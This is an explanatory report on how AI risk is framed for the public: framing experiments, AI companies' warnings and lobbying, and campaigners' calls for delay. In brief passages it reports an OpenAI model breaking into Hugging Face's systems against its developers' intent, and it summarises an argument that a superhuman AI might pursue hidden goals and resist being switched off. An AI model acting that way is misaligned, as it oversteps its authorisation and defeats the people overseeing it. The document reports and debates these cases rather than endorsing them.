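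Engagious calls the effect sizable, but it didn't assign people at random to the two scripts, and it also changed other passages. For example, the second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. The firm was also looking for a message in support of safety rules. It tested an opposing, optimistic script and dismissed its arguments as weak, but supporters of faster AI development would presumably have written a better one. Even so, the incident is a reason to doubt that extinction would still rank as low as it did in October 2025, when people had fewer real events to connect it with.

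Participants in these focus groups supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This fits the randomized experiments well, and it may mean that people don't need to be afraid to support such policies.

Other groups that run or fund framing research also have aims. FrameWorks Institute wants to move public discussion away from corporate interests and inevitable harms, toward ways of designing AI that reduce bias. The Charles Koch Foundation, a funder with libertarian leanings, paid for the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues. An interested party can run a fair experiment, and random assignment protects the comparison between groups, but the party's aims can still influence which messages are tested, which questions are asked and whether the results are published.

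### The race with China

The race narrative, which stresses the danger of falling behind a rival, has been tested much less. The main experiment, in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tested several messages about an AI arms race between the US and China. All but one had little effect on people's preferences. The exception, a message about the risks of such a race, led to a 27% reduction in agreement that the US should invest more in military AI. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and it dealt with military spending, not with whether companies should slow down.

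Recent polls show that people value both American leadership in AI and AI safety. In a survey for RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, respondents rated the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and their answers broadly matched the White House's view that the US is in a competitive race. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that, in April 2026, a majority of voters who had to choose preferred stricter AI rules even if they might let China take the lead. Republicans supported regulation less than other voters did.

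These answers don't measure how persuasive the race narrative is, because Change Research didn't ask a second group of voters the same question without mentioning China. If, for example, 75% of that group had chosen stricter rules, compared with 55% of those who heard about China, the mention of China would have lowered support by 20 points and still left a majority. The Engagious focus groups suggest that the race narrative might affect some conservative men most. These men worried that nothing would restrain China if the US restrained itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement, which would slow both countries.

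### Does fear of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics of the catastrophic-risk narrative, which stresses loss of control, mass casualties or extinction from AI, often accept that it changes minds. They object that it makes people neglect the damage AI already does. In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its contrast between "fearmongering narratives" and serious discussion of actual risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that members of Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

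The distraction hypothesis has seldom had a careful statement, so Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, pieced one together from newspapers and blogs. The argument starts from the claim that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
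- AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Politicians aim their bills at AI systems that don't exist yet.

The claim that talk of extinction is a distraction also depends on these effects, if they occur, drawing attention away from the harms of today's AI. Whether companies encourage this on purpose is a separate question, since a distraction can happen by accident.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the simpler question of whether reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with an introductory text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity.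 A second group read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The same readers also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June increase could be chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. If worry about catastrophe pushed out worry about present harms, the ratings for present harms should have fallen. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

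In the May experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after the same adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in June with a larger sample and found an increase of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. The interval around the June figure extends down to a decrease of about 0.2 points, and a simple average of the two experiments gives a decrease of about 0.15. Catastrophe headlines may therefore make present harms seem very slightly less serious, but they come nowhere near replacing concern about present harms with concern about catastrophe.

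### Legislators, journalists and funders

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come close to settling the hypothesis for individual concern, but they can't settle it for institutions. A survey respondent can give every harm a high score, whereas institutions must divide limited time and money. A legislative committee that uses a day for rogue AI has one less day for hearings on biased hiring software, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Institutions can also change course while public opinion stays the same, because a minister listens to a new adviser or an editor thinks that extinction will sell more papers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented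 harms less visible.

The evidence on policymakers mostly counts against the claim that warnings about extinction distract them from present harms. In October 2023, after months of prominent warnings of this kind, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. That month Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Yet she described the order as "quite comprehensive". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, local officials across the US expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and most of them favored policies on issues such as data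 privacy and unemployment caused by AI.

The critics have better evidence from Britain. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophe-related subjects, while the fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organizers explained that existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. This division of labor is sensible if those processes address the harms, but otherwise it distracts from them.

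Funding for work on present harms grew in at least some places. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced they would spend more than $200 million on present harms. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been well under way before extinction became a prominent topic.

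There is less evidence on journalists, and most of it concerns what their readers searched for. Google searches for AI ethics rose after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. When interest in extinction rose, interest in AI and copyright tended to fall, while interest in most other present harms showed no clear change. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" have stayed extremely low, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. A present harm seems to have raised interest in regulation after years of extinction warnings had not. However, search data can't show which stories editors left out.

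After reviewing this kind of evidence, Swoboda and colleagues judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported". They point out that investment in AI probably soared because of ChatGPT rather than talk about extinction, and that executives also dominated policy debates in tobacco and energy. They accept that some tradeoffs are real. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

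Their conclusion is reasonable for 2023 and 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker than a randomized experiment would provide. Interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT, so funding for work on present harms could have risen and still been lower than it would have been without the extinction warnings. Some of the people weighing the evidence have also taken a side in the debate. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, and the paper relies heavily on an analysis of policies, grants and searches by someone who works in AI governance and leans toward the catastrophic-risk camp.

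Arvind Narayanan's change of mind carries more weight because he is a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI. He has said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He gave up the institutional version as well as the individual one, because he had seen campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risks benefit from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

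The race narrative may compete more strongly for legislators' attention than the catastrophic-risk narrative does. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race narrative is crowding out meaningful policy. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article is reporting and doesn't measure the effect, but critics of the catastrophic-risk narrative think that narrative crowds out policy in the same way.

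### From a survey answer to a vote

Nearly everyone in these experiments read one text and answered questions immediately. Bingaman et al. and Brodeur et al. both call for research on how long the effects last and what repeated exposure does. In experiments on other political issues, framing effects have often shrunk within days or weeks. Repetition might offset this, since people who follow the news see many warnings about AI. But concern in Pew's surveys has hardly changed since 2023, despite three years of warnings and promises.

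Competing messages may be part of the reason. Outside an experiment, people hear several frames and pay more attention to sources they already trust. Bingaman and colleagues gave one group both the hopeful and the threatening sentence, and its average of 2.55 fell between those of the groups given only one. Each sentence alone had such a small effect that the study could hardly have detected one canceling out the other. The newer experiments with longer texts gave each participant only one side, or in Johanna's case a mixture by a single author, so they probably overstate how much either side would sway people in a real argument. A Belgian experiment on government use of AI found that people's existing attitudes to government, privacy and AI mattered more than the message they read.

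Changed attitudes also don't reliably change behavior. Brodeur's negative text made people say they would use chatbots less in the next six months, by 9.3 points on the 200-point scale, but it had no clear effect on whether they preferred an AI-enabled thermostat, fridge or washing machine to an ordinary one. In Johanna's experiment, the fear and hope articles made readers slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or talk about the risks, but nobody checked whether they did.

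Getting people to vote on AI is even harder, because it has to matter to them more than other issues do. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the US and four European countries in June 2025, and they ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Jobs topped the message test, but in the foundation's focus groups, people who worried about losing work to AI rarely thought of it as something for the government to solve. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

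## Why do AI companies warn about their own products?

Many of the warnings people hear about AI come from the companies that sell it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both companies kept building more powerful models. According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, "critics hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". People who see a warning as marketing are unlikely to accept it as a reason to delay AI development.

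### Five explanations and their predictions

Executives may simply believe their warnings. If so, one would expect them to have worried before they had a product to sell, and to say the same things in private. One would also expect them to act against their commercial interests at times, for instance by releasing a model late or backing a binding rule that costs their company money.

A warning can also work as an advertisement, because a technology that could end civilization must be powerful. If executives give warnings for this reason, we would expect them to talk about dangers that make their models look capable, such as an AI that outwits its makers, and keep quiet about embarrassing ones, such as biased or invented answers. We would also expect the warnings to cluster around product launches and funding rounds, and to stop when they begin to put customers off.

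Companies might also use fear of AI to get rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them. A compulsory audit costing $5 million, for example, would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. A company with this motive would probably ask for rules with high fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small firms. Firms can also capture regulation by persuading officials to weaken it for everyone, but frightening them would be a poor way to do that.

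Warnings may help AI companies hire. Some of the researchers they compete for are afraid of AI and may prefer an employer that takes that fear seriously. A company that warns for this reason would probably keep doing so even when it gains nothing from customers or legislators, and would probably tolerate employees who criticize it in public.

The last explanation is legal liability. A company that has disclosed a danger can argue that its customers knew about it. If this is the motive, we would expect companies to give users specific, written warnings about the harms most likely to lead to lawsuits, and to lobby for protection from those lawsuits. Speeches about extinction are poorly suited to this purpose, because no one would be left to sue after an extinction, and after a lesser disaster the speeches may help a plaintiff prove that the company foresaw it.

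A company, or even one person, can have several of these motives at once. A founder who is afraid of AI may notice that talking about the danger attracts good engineers and gets meetings with senators, while the company's lawyers try to weaken a bill to regulate it. Companies are also more likely to survive if their founders' fears help the business, so a sincere belief can be profitable without anyone having planned it.

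### Before and after there was something to sell

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed the public statements of Big Tech leaders for The Obsolete Newsletter and found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm to say explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. If such warnings were good for the technology business, these leaders should be making most of them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, so Huang evidently didn't need to stoke fear of AI to benefit from the boom.

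Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2015, nearly a year before its formal founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't expect everyone to go extinct, and the only downside he specified in a September 2024 essay was disruption to the labor market. The early date is evidence that he was sincere. The later softening is evidence against the idea that the warnings are advertising, because he had far more to sell by then.

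One of Lovely's readers objected that Altman's record also fits someone who used warnings of danger to raise money for a new organization and dropped them once they became inconvenient. Lovely accepted that this might have happened but guessed that Altman meant what he wrote in 2015. The advertising explanation is therefore most plausible for young companies that are short of money and attention. It fits Anthropic less well, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an optimistic essay in 2024 and returned to stronger warnings in 2026, when the company was worth far more.

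### The Senate hearings

The US Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 are a good place to check whether AI companies frighten legislators into friendly rules. At the first, in May 2023, Altman told senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He asked for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most powerful AI systems. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) sorts passages from all six "Oversight of AI" hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, about 15 hours of testimony, into recurring themes.

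Leach identifies three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are protecting American values by building it. None of these is a warning of catastrophe. The belief that AI is inevitable did the most to rule out delay. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

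Leach's suggestion that industry taught senators to think this way is harder to establish. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said at the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Leach presents Senator Cory Booker as taking up the same metaphor, but Booker had used it at the first hearing. Leach also describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper lists only eight of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings as belonging to that industry alone. It lists two more, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as both academic and industry, and Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause. Leach was looking for industry-friendly framings from the start and did not count how often anyone mentioned danger, so the study can't show that warnings were rare.

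The hearings give mixed support to the idea that companies wanted to burden their competitors. The license Altman proposed is the kind of fixed cost that this explanation predicts companies would support. But he also said that new laws should not stop innovation by smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects, which release their models for anyone to use. Leach reads this as an attempt to benefit from the appeal of small business. Taken at face value, Altman's statement implies that OpenAI and its largest rivals would bear most of the cost, although licensing could still keep a small company from growing into one of them. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Such rules would put more of the burden on IBM's customers than Altman's license would.

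### OpenAI in Brussels

A month after Altman's testimony, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents to show that OpenAI had worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. The Act puts strict requirements on AI systems it classes as "high-risk". According to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI lobbied in the EU for the relaxation of regulation* (2023), OpenAI argued in 2022 that general-purpose systems should not be in that class, and several of its proposed amendments ended up in the Act's text.

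OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views. In a statement carried by International Business Times, it said it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had commented on the draft based on that experience. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarized the paper OpenAI wrote for officials in 2022 as "trust us to self-regulate".

The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI wanted strict rules for the most powerful systems and light ones for the general-purpose models it was already selling. Someone worried mainly about future AI could sincerely want that, and so could a company that wanted to delay regulation. But the European rule was close to becoming law and would have applied to OpenAI's products, while the American license was only a proposal. When a company supports a hypothetical rule but resists a real one,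 its resistance is better evidence of what it will give up for safety.

The lobbying doesn't look like an attempt to burden competitors, because the change would have helped every company that made general-purpose AI. It doesn't look like scaremongering either, because OpenAI tried to reassure officials in Brussels that it had the risks under control.

### Rules that cost something

American state legislation has more directly tested the companies' willingness to accept the burdens of regulation. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, would have imposed binding safety requirements. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, as Lovely notes, although Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency a year earlier.

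Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047. It wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for "causing actual catastrophes" rather than decide in advance which precautions they should take, according to a passage from its letter discussed in the comments on the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. This is evidence against the liability explanation, since a company trying to escape liability would be unlikely to propose it as the main tool. But the proposal would also have meant less enforcement before a disaster, which seems inconsistent with the company's worry about irreversible disasters. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained that laws written before the risks were clear might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers.

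Anthropic did endorse SB 53, the California law that followed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and pay penalties if they break them. Anthropic said the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", so the law would change little for Anthropic, except to make those practices harder to abandon. The law exempts start-ups and smaller companies, whereas a company trying to burden them should want them included. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions before it passed.

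Other states followed a similar pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers state bills up to June 2026. The strictest bills made little progress, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. This is the best evidence for the ordinary form of regulatory capture, in which companies' existing practices become the legal standard. Legislators might also copy those practices because they know companies can follow them, and neither explanation requires anyone to have warned of extinction.

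Delaying a product can also hurt a company commercially. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thought this had "real commercial consequences". A company that sincerely believed its warnings would be expected to make this kind of sacrifice, though this is Amodei's own account. A delay is better evidence of sincerity when it is not publicized, because publicly withholding a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, draws attention to how powerful it is.

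### Anthropic's leaked bill

By June 2026 Amodei was arguing that transparency laws were no longer enough and that the government should regulate the most capable models somewhat as it regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block a release. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal.

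On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes the bill's thresholds for blocking a model, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines how the blocking would work. The draft was weaker than Anthropic's public position in several places.

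| | Anthropic in public, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators who certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
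| Who decides | The government, with safeguards against political favoritism | A federal court, without deference to the department or the evaluators |
| State laws on frontier AI | Stay, unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous | Federal law overrides them |

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected self-certified evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override laws in California, New York and Illinois that Amodei had listed in June among those Anthropic helped to pass.

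A spokesperson for Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented proposals the company had been advocating to lawmakers since June. This claim has some support. Amodei's essay had asked for protection against arbitrary government decisions, and a court provides some. Hashim, a critic of the draft, says its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research are better than those in the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress that would also override state laws on frontier AI. But self-certification is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for evaluators "authorized and inspected by the government".

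Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic was on the defensive within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

Advertising can't explain the draft, because the bill was confidential. A wish to burden competitors doesn't explain it well either, since the audits would be cheap. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic wanted some binding rules but also wanted protection from the people who would enforce them. It had reason to be nervous about those people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, in June the company was fighting the Pentagon in court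 over its blacklisting as a supply chain risk while preparing to sell shares to the public. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, judged that Anthropic feared a government that enforced rules against Anthropic more than one that couldn't enforce them against everyone.

### Does fear sell?

Critics of the industry put more weight on how useful the warnings are to the companies. In *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, the columnist Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and thinks it has worked brilliantly. Olson considers talk of extinction passé and says that executives now present AI as a job killer instead. This is a better sales pitch than extinction, which offers customers nothing, because it could well appeal to employers who want to cut their wage bill.

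In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. From 1953, tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, instead point to enormous future risks, which makes present risks look small and suggests that only the companies that made AI can control it. None of the executives who signed the 2023 call for a moratorium observed it. Later that year, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and moments later praised American companies' voluntary rules. Within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

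Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on this in secret and thinks it more likely that they saw how powerful the story was and went ahead with it. Even so, Kayser-Bril is inferring a strategy from its results. Von der Leyen may have wanted a weaker AI Act for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind the US and China. A company that sincerely wants everyone to pause might also refuse to pause alone. And when OpenAI wanted to change the Act, it offered reassurance, which is much closer to what tobacco companies used to do. The nuclear industry had grounds to raise alarm long before AI companies did, yet Kayser-Bril mentions that it always played down catastrophic risk. That is puzzling if alarm is such an effective defense against regulation.

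Academic work on hype, meaning exaggerated promises that attract attention and money, suggests how warnings could benefit AI companies financially. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes "deep hype" as promises so large and distant that nobody can check them now, which can keep investors interested for years, unlike short-lived ordinary hype. A danger on the same scale supports the promise and lets investors present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, add that saying a technology can destroy civilization "implicitly certifies its immense power" and therefore its market value. In their view, even protesters who attack AI as a single unstoppable force help to advertise it.

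Both papers explain in theory how alarm might raise a company's value, but neither measures whether it does. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closer to measuring this. People who read catastrophe headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, though that doesn't mean they thought it more capable of ordinary work such as accounting. The 2024 experiment with longer news articles is evidence against the idea that alarm helps companies, because readers of the article on risks became less supportive of developing AI.

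Valuations are even harder to interpret. The New Republic set Amodei's June warnings beside news that Anthropic was approaching a $1 trillion valuation ahead of its stock market listing. The valuation news came first, so those warnings can't have caused it, though earlier ones might have contributed. Economists would normally use an event study, which compares a share's movement on a given day with the movement predicted from the whole market. If a share rose 3% on the day of a warning and the market's movement implied 1%, the warning might account for the other 2 percentage points. But OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they gave most of their warnings. Companies also tend to describe a model's dangers when they announce it, so investors react to both at once.

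People in the industry seem to think the warnings hurt the industry. According to Amodei, it has become popular in AI circles to say that the technology needs "better marketing". He rejects this idea because he thinks the public is right to be worried. In September 2026, Axios described AI companies as "in full panic" over public dislike of AI. Fear could still impress investors or corporate buyers while it alienates everyone else, but it also brings demands for regulation from both parties, which is a serious drawback for a sales pitch.

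### Warnings from people who quit

Someone who has left a company no longer needs to advertise its products or recruit for it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months there. In a post on X that had 142 million views within about a day and a half, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and led its research on making AI do what people intend, agreed publicly. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

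The episode fits sincere belief best. It is difficult to read as marketing, because a company might like customers to hear that its product is frighteningly powerful, but not that it has no plan for controlling what comes next, especially shortly before selling shares. The episode is also compatible with recruiting, since a company that wants to hire worried researchers has to let them speak. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing development, so companies have many such people to keep happy. Lovely, however, thinks companies no longer need doomsday fears to attract engineers, if they ever did.

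Others had left before Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, quit Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Some gave up more than others by leaving. Hinton was 75 and at the end of a long career, Leike soon joined Anthropic, and Coxon had spent only four months in the job. Researchers who fear AI are also more likely to take safety jobs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

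A company's motive for issuing a warning doesn't determine whether the warning is true. Knowing the motive mainly helps people decide how far to rely on a claim they can't check, such as Hubinger's 10%. The size of the audience doesn't help with that decision. Posts by Leike and Sharma, with messages much like Coxon's, drew 6.1 million and about 1 million views. Lichtenberg suggests that anger over data centers had prepared the public for the later message. Lichtenberg also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. Evidence that outsiders can examine, such as the traces an OpenAI model left when it broke into Hugging Face's systems, doesn't depend on anyone's motives for discussing it.

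## How do campaigners argue for delay, and how do opponents answer?

Campaigners outside the AI companies have asked for a longer delay than most company heads would accept. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defined as AI that could significantly outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

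The statement applies strong precaution to training. It is narrower than the institute's 2023 letter, since companies could keep improving ordinary AI, but it sets no end date for the prohibition. Its conditions are also hard to check. Scientists would have to agree on the safety of a system that nobody had built, and companies could approach superintelligence in small steps with no agreement on which step crossed the line. Supporters can reply that engineers have to make a safety case for a nuclear reactor before they build it. Engineers can do so because they understand the physics well enough to predict how a design will behave, and nobody can yet do the same for AI. Supporters see this as a reason to wait, while opponents see a condition that no developer could ever meet.

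### The case for stopping everywhere

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a worldwide halt. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from how companies make AI models. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the finished system will try to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who use contraception. A company might likewise train an AI to be helpful and get one that pursues something else as soon as it can.

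Critics of this comparison point out that developers, unlike evolution, can choose the training data, examine the result and correct it. Such corrections have made models much more obedient. But the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems did something its developers had not intended, so training doesn't yet produce reliable behavior. That failure is still very different from a model wiping people out.

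The book then argues that almost any ambitious goal takes energy and materials. People need those too, and might try to switch the system off, so a superhuman AI could destroy humanity without hating it. The book adds that engineers can learn from a collapsed bridge and try again, but nobody would be left to do so after an AI destroyed humanity.

David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises President Trump, doubts that any one system would get so far ahead. According to Fortune (2025), he expects many specialized AI agents to share the work and open-source models to prevent a monopoly. This is a good answer to the fear that one company will dominate, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, because several competing superhuman systems might be no easier for people to control than one.

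Other critics object to putting any number on the danger. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider such probabilities meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the passage from their book *AI Snake Oil*. Their objection counts against the near-certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, but it doesn't make the risk zero, and weak precaution allows governments to act without a number.

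The size of the risk matters more when judging the remedy that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. They want a treaty that restricts the most advanced chips, and governments ready to destroy a data center that violates it. These measures are worth their risks if extinction is nearly certain otherwise, but if the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, a war over a data center might be the greater danger.

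### Present harms and the data center bill

Critics who stress present harms argue for delay without relying on forecasts. They point to unfair hiring software, surveillance, teenagers who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots, and rising electricity bills near data centers. They argue that the public has little reason to let a company expand before it fixes the products it already sells. Many of them reject talk of superintelligence. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, treat predictions of doom and of paradise as two versions of the same hype.

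Opponents dispute how large these harms are. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because there hadn't been massive evidence of such discrimination. They reply that evidence may be scarce because some harms are harder to measure than others. Even when developers train a language model not to insult a group of people, researchers still find subtler prejudice in the ideas and words the model associates with that group.

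Sacks gave a similar answer to Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could push unemployment as high as 20%. According to KION, a Californian television station, he thought it "very hard to replace a human job entirely" and easier to replace pieces of it. But replacing pieces can still eliminate jobs. If software takes over 30% of a ten-person team's work and the amount of work stays the same, the employer needs only seven people. Sacks's argument is stronger if cheaper work leads customers to order more of it.

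Opponents can also ask for a narrower remedy than delay. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, whether a manager or a program makes the decision, and a state could make data centers pay the full cost of their power lines instead of banning new data centers.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers, to last until Congress passed safeguards covering safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment. Sanders first called for a moratorium in December 2025, saying it would give democracy "a chance to catch up". He has repeated Hinton's warnings about losing control of AI, while Ocasio-Cortez is better known for campaigning against sexual deepfakes. Some supporters of the moratorium expect AI to cause human extinction, while others think talk of extinction is marketing.

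Campaigners with different concerns can work together because data centers are involved in nearly everything they object to. Companies need data centers to train frontier models, the facilities use a neighborhood's power and water, and they run the software that might replace someone's job. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people support the same action without agreeing on why.

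Supporters of the moratorium disagree again about what should end it. Lower bills might satisfy a neighbor and protection against layoffs might satisfy a union, but neither would satisfy Yudkowsky. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez combine the conditions, which keeps every group interested until Congress has met every condition. Combining them also supports their opponents' complaint that the moratorium would in practice be a ban.

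### What each camp gains by borrowing

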